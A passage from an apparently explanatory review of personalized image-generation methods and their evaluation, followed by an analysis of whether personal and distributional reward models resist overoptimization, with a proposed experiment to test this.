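| Picture A, in mist | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Picture B, in a storm | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dina's weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Emil's weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Dina's reward is 1.6 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.9 for A and 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 1.1 means she picks A 75% of the time. Emil's rewards are 0.5 for A and 2.2 for B, so he picks A 15% of the time.

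PIPE finds the weights by logistic regression on the user's choices. Suppose Dina is a new user whose weights all start at zero, and she picks A over B. The scores of A minus those of B are (2, −2, −1). With all weights at zero, the predicted probability of her choice was 0.5, so a learning step of size 0.2 adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) × (2, −2, −1) to the weights. Her new weights are (0.2, −0.2, −0.1), which raise the predicted probability of her choice to 0.71.

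The negative weight for detail is a mistake that arose only because B happened to be more detailed. If Dina then picks the more detailed of two otherwise equal pictures, with a score difference of (0, 0, 1), the next step brings that weight back to about zero. When a user has made fewer choices than there are types, many sets of weights fit those choices equally well, so a small K suits users with short histories. But no set of weights can describe a taste that the K types don't cover.

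Ryu and colleagues use the weights as the user embedding. An IP-Adapter feeds this embedding into the generator through added cross-attention layers, much like PPD's. They then fine-tune the resulting model with Diffusion-DPO. PIPE's win rate is 66.2% against SDXL and 63.2% against PPD.

The abstract doesn't identify the judge, so these figures are hard to compare with PPD's own. PPD's advantage in this test seems small, though, since it would beat SDXL about 53% of the time if both win rates fit one Bradley–Terry scale.

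### PAT: a personal reward for a frozen generator

PAT, which dates from October 2026, also represents a user by a list of weights, but it leaves the generator alone. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. A language model labels 50,000 pictures with about 500 visual attributes, such as rough texture or a gloomy mood. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, reduces these labels to 50 numbers.
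2. An evaluator learns to score any picture and prompt on 50 matching dimensions. Its training also pushes every score to be higher for pictures that people chose.
3. PAT fits 50 weights to a user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. A penalty on large weights keeps a few choices from having too much effect.
4. To make a picture, PAT adjusts the starting noise z to raise the user's reward.

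If G(c, z) is the picture that the generator makes from prompt c and noise z, each adjustment has the form

$$z \leftarrow z + \ell\, \nabla_z\, r_u\big(c, G(c, z)\big),$$

where ℓ is the step size. Bai, Hu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 30 denoising steps and made 30 adjustments. A picture therefore takes about 900 denoising steps instead of 30, plus the work of tracing the reward back through all of them. In return, PAT can use any generator that allows this calculation, without training it.

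PAT sets each user's weights to λ = g + b, where g is the same for everyone and b is the user's own deviation. The penalty applies to b, so a user with little data stays close to the average. This split raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for users with 21 to 30 training choices but made no difference for those with 11 to 20, who should benefit most.

Bai, Hu and colleagues tested the rewards on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding out 50 choices from each. PAT predicted 77.1% of these choices correctly, compared with 69.5% for a version that used the same weights for everyone. The 7.6-point gain is good evidence of personalization because the two versions are otherwise alike. The absolute accuracy is less informative because these users had made the most choices, and their training choices also helped improve the evaluator. The test also held out pairs of pictures rather than whole prompts,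 so choices from one prompt could appear in both the training and test sets.

GPT-5.5 judged the generated images. It wrote a profile of each user from ten real choices, then picked the image that better fitted the profile. It was told to ignore image quality.

| Method | Win rate over Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|
| PAT | 63.0% |
| PPD, rebuilt by Bai, Hu and colleagues | 58.5% |
| Written profile added to the prompt | 55.7% |

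PAT's pictures had no consistent advantage on PickScore, HPS, CLIP or an aesthetic predictor, with win rates from 45% to 52%, so general improvement is an unlikely explanation for the 63%. The PPD result lacks this check. However, the judge's instructions list aspects such as brushstrokes, palette and mood, which come from the same set of categories that PAT's 50 dimensions summarize. The judge may therefore be more sensitive than a user would be to the qualities that PAT changes.

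### Comments, repeated choices and edits

PAT took its attributes from ViPer, the method of Salehi and colleagues, which asks people to explain their taste. A new user comments on at least eight pictures from a varied set, and a language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes. If E is the generator's text encoder, ViPer replaces the prompt's embedding with

$$E(\text{prompt}) + \beta\,\big[E(\text{likes}) - E(\text{dislikes})\big],$$

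and also steers each denoising step in the same direction. The user sets β with a slider, from 0 for an ordinary picture to 1 for full personalization. Nobody has to retrain the generator, and the comments are a one-time effort. The language model that reads them learned from 5,000 simulated people, whose comments GPT-4 wrote.

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes MultiBO, a method for someone who has a particular picture in mind and can't get any closer to it with words. In each of 50 rounds, the user picks the closest of four variations. The method then updates an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with each possible variation and proposes four more, some near the best so far and some further away. It creates the variations by warping the generator's internal features early in denoising.

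Offering people four pictures to choose from worked much better than offering two. Results got worse with ten, which Rajagopalan and colleagues attribute to people choosing less reliably. It takes 200 pictures and 50 decisions to produce one final picture, and nothing learned carries over to the next prompt.

Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization*, personalize edits to existing pictures. Asked to edit a picture of a sofa, their language model might write "make it hot pink" for one user and "make it worn leather" for another, and an image model carries out the instruction. A graph links each user to liked and disliked attributes, and users who share attributes count as neighbours. The training loss is

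$$L = L_u + 0.15 \times (\text{weighted average of } L_v \text{ over the neighbours } v),$$

where L_u is the DPO loss for user u's choice and L_v is the loss for the same choice if neighbour v had made it. Each choice therefore also counts as weak evidence about similar people. A user who always adds a stone fireplace might get exposed beams too, because neighbours who like fireplaces often add beams.

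### Who judged the pictures

The win rates of these methods measure different things.

| Method | Whose taste | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD | three scoring models | the same scoring models | 61% to 93% over Stable Cascade |
| PPD | 469 real users | GPT-4o | 81% over Stable Cascade |
| PIPE | not stated in the abstract | not stated in the abstract | 66.2% over SDXL |
| PAT | 631 real users | GPT-5.5 | 63.0% over Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
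| ViPer | 20 real users | the same 20 people | 65.4% ranked their own picture first of eight |
| MultiBO | people with a target picture | 30 other volunteers | 70.8% win rate; next best method 31.8% |
| Collaborative editing | 10 simulated users | 50 people guessing for them | 61.6% chose it from three |

Only the ViPer result comes from people judging pictures made for their own taste. Salehi and colleagues showed each person eight pictures made from the same prompt, one based on that person's comments and seven based on other people's. Random guessing would rank the person's own picture first 12.5% of the time. All eight pictures went through the same kind of processing, so general appeal can't explain the result.

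In another test, the other seven pictures came from the ordinary generator, and people ranked the personalized one first 86.1% of the time. That is about 20 points higher than in ViPer's stricter test, which roughly indicates how much a comparison with an unpersonalized generator can inflate a method's results. PPD, PIPE and PAT all report this easier comparison. But only 20 people took part, and nobody has run the stricter test on all these methods.

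MultiBO's volunteers judged how closely each result resembled a known target, which is a fair test of reaching a target but doesn't measure much about their taste. In the editing study, people read a simulated user's likes and dislikes and guessed which edit that user would prefer. When asked which edit looked better regardless of the request, 46.5% chose the collaborative method, so some of its lead is probably due to general appeal.

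*Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) proposes a benchmark, based on users' histories, that scores visual quality separately from how well the images distinguish one user from another. Separate scores are useful because a generator can make excellent pictures that are the same for everyone, or pictures that vary greatly between users but that nobody likes.

### How personalization goes wrong

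A personalized generator can fail to follow the prompt. Dang and colleagues found that when they appended a written profile to the caption, the pictures often followed the profile and lost the prompt's subject. Salehi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite prompts, and it sometimes left out key concepts. A separate input with adjustable strength makes this easier to control. ViPer's pictures stayed faithful to the prompt as long as the strength setting, β, was no higher than 1. PAT's pictures matched their prompts about as well as the ordinary generator's, with an average CLIP score of 0.281 compared with 0.283. Individual failures may not show up in an average, so a developer should also look for prompts where the score drops sharply.

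Any reward that is a weighted sum can lead a generator to exaggerate. If Ben's weight for vivid colour is positive, a more vivid picture always scores higher, even if Ben likes only a little extra colour. Errors in the weights make this worse. In a test with simulated users, PAT predicted 89% of one user's choices correctly but gave PickScore a weight of 0.44 when the true value was 0.22. This error hardly matters when ranking existing pictures, but a generator that maximizes the reward will push twice as hard toward a higher PickScore. Limiting the number of adjustments helps, as does a slider. A developer could also add a squared term to the reward, so that it peaks at the amount of colour the user likes.

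A profile can also record what users happened to ask for as if it were what they like. One of PPD's profiles mentions front grilles and large windows, presumably because the user had requested pictures of cars, and PPD then used that profile for a picture of a needle-felted palm tree. In the editing study, a simulated child who loved unicorns and rainbows got them on helmets, guitars and watchtowers. Dunlop and colleagues warn that such a system could trap people in a "filter bubble" of familiar styles. Making a few pictures in each batch without the profile would let users choose something new, and their choices could then help correct the profile.

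Having too few examples makes all of these problems more likely. If everyone judged the same four pairs of pictures, their choices could separate them into at most 16 groups, because four two-way choices have only 16 possible outcomes. PPD picks its four examples at random, and Dang and colleagues suggest choosing more informative ones. PAT's results don't show how well it would work with so little data, since every user in the test had at least 11 training choices and 390 of the 631 had more than 60.

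Data from other users can help when a new user's history is short. *Premier* (2026) builds the new user's embedding as a weighted combination of known users' embeddings and learns only the weights, which makes the embedding more stable. The method depends on having known users with similar tastes. In Dunlop and colleagues' system, a new user with no history and no close neighbours gets generic edits. That is a sensible default, and a developer could strengthen personalization as the profile gets better at predicting the user's next choices.

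## Whether personal and distributional targets resist overoptimization

Ana's personal reward model is still a proxy, so a generator optimized against it can exploit its errors just as it can exploit a pooled model's. A better target could make pictures improve more for the same amount of optimization, or let them keep improving for longer before they get worse. Most of the evidence is about how much pictures improve, and very little of it shows when they start to get worse.

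### The PAMELA steering study

Maerten and colleagues ran the most direct test with people. They chose 18 prompts and six users whose ratings had helped train the PAMELA predictor, and used prompt search to find a picture for each user. At each step, a language model wrote 20 variations of the prompt, with instructions to change things like lighting, composition and mood but keep the content, and Flux 2 made the pictures. The search ran for up to five steps and stopped early if two steps brought no improvement. They also ran the same search with HPSv3 and Q-Align.

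Each prompt had nine pictures: six personal ones, two from the pooled models and one from the original prompt. Participants saw two pictures at a time, without knowing where they came from, and picked the one they preferred. The 7,650 comparisons produced ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points means a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Picture | Elo rating | Win rate against the original prompt's picture | Win rate against HPSv3's picture |
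|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% | 65% |
| Tuned to someone else | 1038 | 53% | 61% |
| Original prompt | 1016 | – | 58% |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% | – |
| Tuned with Q-Align | 922 | 37% | 45% |

Optimizing pictures for HPSv3 or Q-Align made them worse than leaving them unoptimized, while optimizing for the PAMELA predictor made them better. But personalization explains only a small part of the difference. Pictures tuned to the viewer scored 106 points higher than HPSv3's, and pictures tuned to another user scored 79 points higher. Matching the picture to the viewer therefore added 27 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% against a picture tuned to someone else.

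Several other things could explain the 79 points. The PAMELA predictor was trained on pictures from Flux 2, the generator the study optimized, and one other recent generator. HPSv3 and Q-Align were trained mostly on older pictures or on photographs. The training labels also differed. The PAMELA predictor used people's slider ratings of how much they liked a picture, HPSv3 used choices between pairs, and Q-Align used average scores. The rule for stopping early may also have mattered, because a search whose scores levelled off sooner would have optimized its reward less.

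The PAMELA predictor can score a picture without any information about the user, and Maerten and colleagues tested it this way on average ratings. Optimizing that score would have been a simple control, showing what a pooled reward with the same training data can do. The resulting pictures might well have ranked above 1038, because a picture tuned to a stranger also reflects that stranger's quirks. The benefit of personalization would then be less than 27 points.

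The 27 points are also uncertain because only six people had pictures tuned to them, 18 each. Maerten and colleagues report that the confidence intervals for both kinds of PAMELA picture don't overlap with the interval for the original pictures. If they calculated these intervals by resampling comparisons rather than people, the intervals are too narrow for conclusions about users in general.

The search was mild, with at most 100 pictures per prompt, and people judged only the end result. One rating per reward model can't show whether the PAMELA pictures were still improving or had already started to get worse.

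Maerten and colleagues also repeated the search for three users and got pictures with similar features both times, such as warm golden light for one user and low camera angles for another. They take this as evidence that the predictor has found real preferences, but a flaw in the predictor would be just as repeatable. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs, and the search moved the scene to a "mystical forest" for one user and a city street for another, despite the instruction to keep the content. Participants only said which picture they preferred, so such changes may not have counted against the predictor.

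### Younger users and saturated colours

Maerten and colleagues then used the predictor to optimize pictures for age groups instead of individuals, by averaging the embeddings of all users in each group. Pictures optimized for younger users were consistently more saturated. They conclude that pooled models score saturated pictures higher because the groups that supplied most of the ratings prefer them.

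This fits the fact that most of HPSv3's annotators were 40 or younger. But the finding describes what the predictor rewards, and Maerten and colleagues don't report asking younger and older people to rate these pictures.

If they are right, the "AI look" has two causes that need different remedies. One is a mismatch of taste, such as a picture that suits a 22-year-old but annoys a 60-year-old. A personal reward could correct that. The other is error, where the generator has pushed saturation beyond what anyone likes. A personal reward could lead to the same error, especially for a young user whose reward model has learned to score more colourful pictures higher.

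### What a higher correlation is worth

There is a simple argument that a more accurate reward gives better pictures. Suppose the scores and the user's ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation ρ. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A picture with score s then has an expected rating of ρs, so picking the highest-scoring of n pictures gives an expected gain of

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times E[\text{highest of } n \text{ normal scores}].$$

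For n = 100, the expected highest score is about 2.51. The PAMELA predictor's Pearson correlation with new users' ratings was 0.47 and HPSv3's was 0.44, so the gains are about 1.18 and 1.11 standard deviations. The predictor's advantage is about 6% at every n, and neither gain falls as n increases.

We can compare this with the steering study by converting the gains to win rates.

| Comparison | Win rate predicted for best of 100 | Win rate in the study |
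|---|---|---|
| PAMELA against original | 81% | 57% |
| HPSv3 against original | 79% | 42% |
| PAMELA against HPSv3 | 52% | 65% |

HPSv3 made pictures worse and the gap between the two models was large, so the argument fails badly here. It implies that both models should improve pictures a lot and that people should hardly notice the difference between them. Prompt search isn't quite the same as picking from 100 random pictures, and the six users' ratings were in the training data, so the predictor's correlation for them was probably higher than 0.47. Neither point explains why HPSv3's pictures lost to the originals.

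A likelier explanation is that the correlations were measured on a fixed set of test pictures of many subjects. The search compares pictures of one subject, which are harder to rank, and moves toward pictures with unusually high scores, which a test set rarely contains. The small difference in correlation between the two models is therefore weak evidence of how they behave under optimization.

### When errors have heavy tails

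The argument also depends on the reward model's errors being normally distributed. If they have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores in a large batch come mostly from errors, and the user gets a picture that the model has badly overrated.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the average quality of outputs above a score threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises, if the errors in the score are independent of true quality and have tails thinner than exponential. The proof also requires that true quality has a finite average and no maximum.

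*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations of best-of-n selection with up to 512 candidates. With normal errors, adding candidates always improved quality. With four heavy-tailed error distributions, quality eventually fell at all six levels of correlation between score and quality. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. In another set of simulations, where the size of the errors differed between candidates, the worst result was below random selection, and one reward that failed still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

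A better-correlated personal model can therefore lose to a pooled one. Suppose a personal model has a correlation of 0.47 with Ana's ratings on 99% of pictures, but the other 1% have some feature that gives them the highest scores, and Ana likes them no more than an average picture. A pooled model has a correlation of 0.44 and no such flaw. Their expected gains in standard deviations are:

| Pictures to choose from | Personal model | Pooled model |
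|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.11 |

With four pictures to choose from, the personal model is slightly better. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and the personal model then picks a flawed one. An accuracy test on 50 of Ana's ratings would probably miss the flaw, because about 60% of such tests contain no flawed picture.

### Few ratings per user

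Personal models may be more likely to have such flaws because each one learns from few ratings. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a paper on personal reward models for text, warns that limited and narrow feedback can make reward hacking worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a limit on how much optimization a dataset can support:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

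Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original generator, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of outputs that would suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the limit. In experiments with language models, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gains.

Suppose Dina has rated 15 pictures, which gives at most 105 comparisons, and p is 1%. The logarithm is then 1.1, which is the divergence from picking the best of about seven pictures. With 300,000 comparisons it is 8.7, which allows picking the best of about 16,000. These numbers are too low for a real personal model, because the theory treats every output as unrelated to the others. A real model can learn from one picture that Dina likes mist and apply this to other pictures, and it can learn shared taste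 from everyone else's ratings.

A rough estimate of someone's taste can also be useful if it has no extreme errors. For the Vienna paintings, a personal model with normally distributed errors would choose better than a perfect model of the mean until its error variance was almost four times the variance of private taste. For faces, where people agree more, the limit is about 1.6 times.

Gaps in the ratings are more dangerous. If Dina has only rated pictures with moderate colour, the model has to extrapolate to score a very muted one. If that score is high, the search will move toward very muted pictures. It would reduce this risk to keep her predicted score close to the pooled score unless her own ratings give good reason to depart from it, or to ask her to rate a few of the optimized pictures.

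### Lowering the score of uncertain pictures

A model that predicts a distribution of scores allows another defence, which is to lower the reward of pictures whose score is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for this. They imagine an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution with a worse one, but pays β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The expected reward in the worst case, including the adversary's payment, is

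$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The formula approaches the mean reward when β is very large and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. If rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues show that several earlier rules for combining reward models are special cases or approximations of the formula.

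This affects a picture differently depending on what the distribution describes. If half of people rate one picture 5 and the other half rate it 2, while everybody rates a bland picture 3.4, the divisive picture has the higher mean, at 3.5.

| β | Divisive picture, exact formula | Divisive picture, bell-curve formula | Bland picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 3.39 | 3.39 | 3.40 |
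| 1 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.25 | 3.40 |

Even slight pessimism ranks the bland picture above the divisive one. At β = 0.5, the bell-curve formula gives the divisive picture a lower score than anyone gave it. In the usual reinforcement learning, which penalizes divergence from the original generator, β also controls how strongly the reward changes the generator. If the two pictures were equally likely before training, at β = 1 the trained generator would make the bland one 2.1 times as often as the divisive one. With plain means, it would make the divisive one slightly more often.

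A penalty on disagreement therefore pushes a generator toward pictures that nobody dislikes but few people love. This penalty can be reasonable for a stranger who will see only one picture, since the developer doesn't know which half the stranger belongs to. It is a mistake for Ana, who would rate the picture 5, because other people's dislike of it doesn't make her own rating uncertain.

If the distribution instead describes the model's possible errors, the penalty lowers the score of a suspicious picture but not a divisive one. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on different samples of the data. If they all predict a mean of 3.5 for the divisive picture, its score stays at 3.5, higher than the bland one's. If four of them give some strange picture a 5 and the fifth gives it a 1, its average is 4.2, but its pessimistic score at β = 1 is only 2.54.

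Hahami and colleagues stress that the method works only if σ follows the model's real errors. Five models estimate the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71%, and models built on the same network may share the same flaw. For heavy-tailed distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the reward instead.

The opposite attitude can also be useful when people can choose from several pictures. A developer may then want some that divide opinion, because each viewer can ignore the ones they dislike. Reversing both minus signs in the formula gives the divisive picture a score of 4.36 at β = 1.

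Some methods deliberately combine disagreement and model error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers rewards when annotators disagree or the model is unsure, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated annotators. The method assumes that rewards are less reliable where annotators disagree, which makes sense when there is a right answer but not when people like different pictures.

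### PURM's results with text

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* tests a penalty of this kind on a language model. The reward model, PURM, predicts a bell curve for each answer, using the same training loss as HPSv3. The penalty depends on how much the curves of two answers overlap. If their standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, their means are d apart and their variances add up to v, then

$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/4v}.$$

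An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with other recent answers, and its reward is μ − 10u. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on this reward, and GPT-4o mini judged its answers against GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Highest win rate against GPT-4o | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.6% | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five Bradley–Terry models | 47.0% | 896 |
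| Lowest of five Bradley–Terry models | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM reached a higher peak, and later, so the penalty delayed overoptimization in this test. Without the penalty, using only the mean of each curve gave about the same results as ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so predicting a distribution helped only when the reward also used its width.

The penalty doesn't separate disagreement from model error. When the researchers reversed training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell. It was also higher for unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text. Both increases are reasonable for text with wrong labels, but choices that split evenly because of taste look the same as randomly reversed labels. On images, the penalty would probably favour bland pictures.

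Another weakness of the overlap measure is that it depends on the distance between the two curves' means. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when the means are four points apart. An output with an extreme score therefore counts as more certain than an ordinary one, unless its curve is also very wide. This is risky because errors do the most damage at extreme scores.

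### What image studies have found

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes BRAID, a method that penalizes images the reward model may score wrongly. The researchers trained a reward model on AVA's photographs and used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple prompts such as "cat". One version of BRAID lowers the reward for images unlike the training photographs. Another trains several reward models on resampled data and penalizes images for differences between the models' scores. Neither version penalizes a photograph just because its raters disagreed.

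BRAID's pictures got higher gold scores than pictures optimized for the same reward without a penalty. The gold score was the LAION aesthetic predictor's rating, or zero if a vision-language model couldn't find the requested object. The higher scores show that the penalty helped keep that object in the pictures, but not that people liked the pictures more, since the LAION predictor has strong biases of its own and was trained partly on AVA's ratings.

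He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use disagreement between reward models in a different way. They train Stable Diffusion 3.5 on one reward and compare its ranking of each batch of pictures with those from ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. They treat pictures that rank much higher on the training reward than on the other two as suspect. They penalize the generator for moving away from a reference copy of itself only on these pictures, about 10% of each batch, and they update the copy during training. They also give extra reward to good pictures that differ from the rest of the batch. The table shows their results when the reward was how accurately the generator wrote text in pictures.

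| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Small penalty on every picture | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.0 |

GARDO kept nearly all the gain in text accuracy without lowering the HPSv3 score. That score began to fall with longer training, so the method may only delay overoptimization. The GARDO paper reports no human ratings.

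GARDO would need a change before being used with a personal reward, because the two models that check the training reward both reflect pooled taste. If Dina loves a muted picture that most people would rate low, her reward ranks it much higher than the pooled models do, and GARDO flags it as suspicious. Checking her reward against models trained on different parts of her own ratings would avoid this, if she has rated enough pictures.

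More general defences also have limits. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that a penalty for moving away from the original generator mostly slowed training. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their pictures showed similar flaws. Training on several rewards at once delayed the flaws and made them milder, but they could still dominate in long runs. Hong and colleagues also found that combining rewards helped only partly, and that artifacts were common across the rewards they tried. They trained a small extra model to lower the score of pictures with artifacts, which made the results more realistic. Since hardly anyone likes artifacts, this is a flaw in how reward models measure shared taste, and predicting each person's rating or the spread of ratings wouldn't necessarily fix it.

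Z-Reward's net human preference of 41.3 percentage points doesn't show whether distributional targets resist overoptimization either, because Jin and colleagues had no matched single-score control and optimized only the mean of the distribution. Their validation scores rose steadily over 10,000 training steps, but Z-Reward itself produced those scores. People compared the original generator with only one optimized version, so their preferences can't show whether an earlier or later version would have been better.

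### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies trains all three kinds of reward model on the same ratings and then optimizes against each one until people like the results less. This experiment could be done with about as much data as existing studies have collected.

1. Ask 200 people to rate 300 pictures each, all from the generator that the study will optimize. With about 15 ratings per picture, this covers 4,000 pictures. Each person should rate 40 of their pictures a second time, to separate private taste from noise.
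2. Train three reward models on these ratings, using the same image encoder and the same network design. One predicts the mean rating, one predicts the spread, and one predicts each person's rating.
3. Generate 1,024 pictures for each of 30 new prompts. Use each reward model to pick the best of the first 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. The amount of optimization is then the same for every model.
4. At least a week later, ask the same 200 people to rate the chosen pictures, mixed with unselected ones and without labels. Each person should also rate the pictures chosen for one randomly selected stranger.

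The final ratings have to be new because the models were trained on the old ones, and they have to come from the same people because only Ana can say whether a picture chosen for her suits her. Three reward models and one stranger comparison, each at five batch sizes, give 20 pictures per prompt. Adding one unselected picture makes 21, so each person would give at most 630 new ratings over 30 prompts. Two models will often choose the same picture, which lowers the total.

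Suppose the difference between one person's ratings of two chosen pictures has a standard deviation of 1.3, in units of the spread of ratings, and the true benefit of personalization varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average difference between two reward models at one batch size would then have a standard error of about 0.03. Under the selection argument, the predicted difference between the PAMELA predictor and HPSv3 at n = 100 is 0.07, which should be large enough to detect.

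How the ratings change as the batches grow matters more than the ratings at any one batch size. If pictures chosen for the viewer stay ahead of pictures chosen for a stranger, the personal model has learned something that survives optimization. If the ratings for all three models start to fall at the same batch size, the likely cause is a flaw in the shared encoder or the training pictures, and changing the target won't help much. If only the personal model's ratings fall, it probably has too little data per person. Retraining it on 10, 50 and 250 ratings per person would show whether more ratings delay the fall.

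The model that predicts the spread of ratings will probably perform much like the model that predicts the mean in the first round, because the experiment ranks pictures by their expected score. A second round should therefore add one penalty for predicted disagreement between people and another for differences between several copies of the same model, which are a sign of model error. If the argument about bland pictures is right, the penalty for disagreement will reduce the number of both very low and very high ratings. The penalty for model error should reduce only the number of very low ones.

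A developer could run a pilot without collecting new ratings. A personal model trained on all 300 of someone's ratings would stand in for that person, and the developer would optimize against models trained on fewer ratings. The pilot would probably understate overoptimization, because the stand-in would share some of the other models' flaws.

Picking the best of 1,024 pictures is also fairly weak optimization, because it can only find pictures the generator already makes. The last stage should fine-tune the generator on each reward, save copies throughout training, and ask the same people to rate pictures from every copy. Fine-tuning a generator for each of 200 people would cost too much, so this stage could use ten of them, including some whose taste is far from average.
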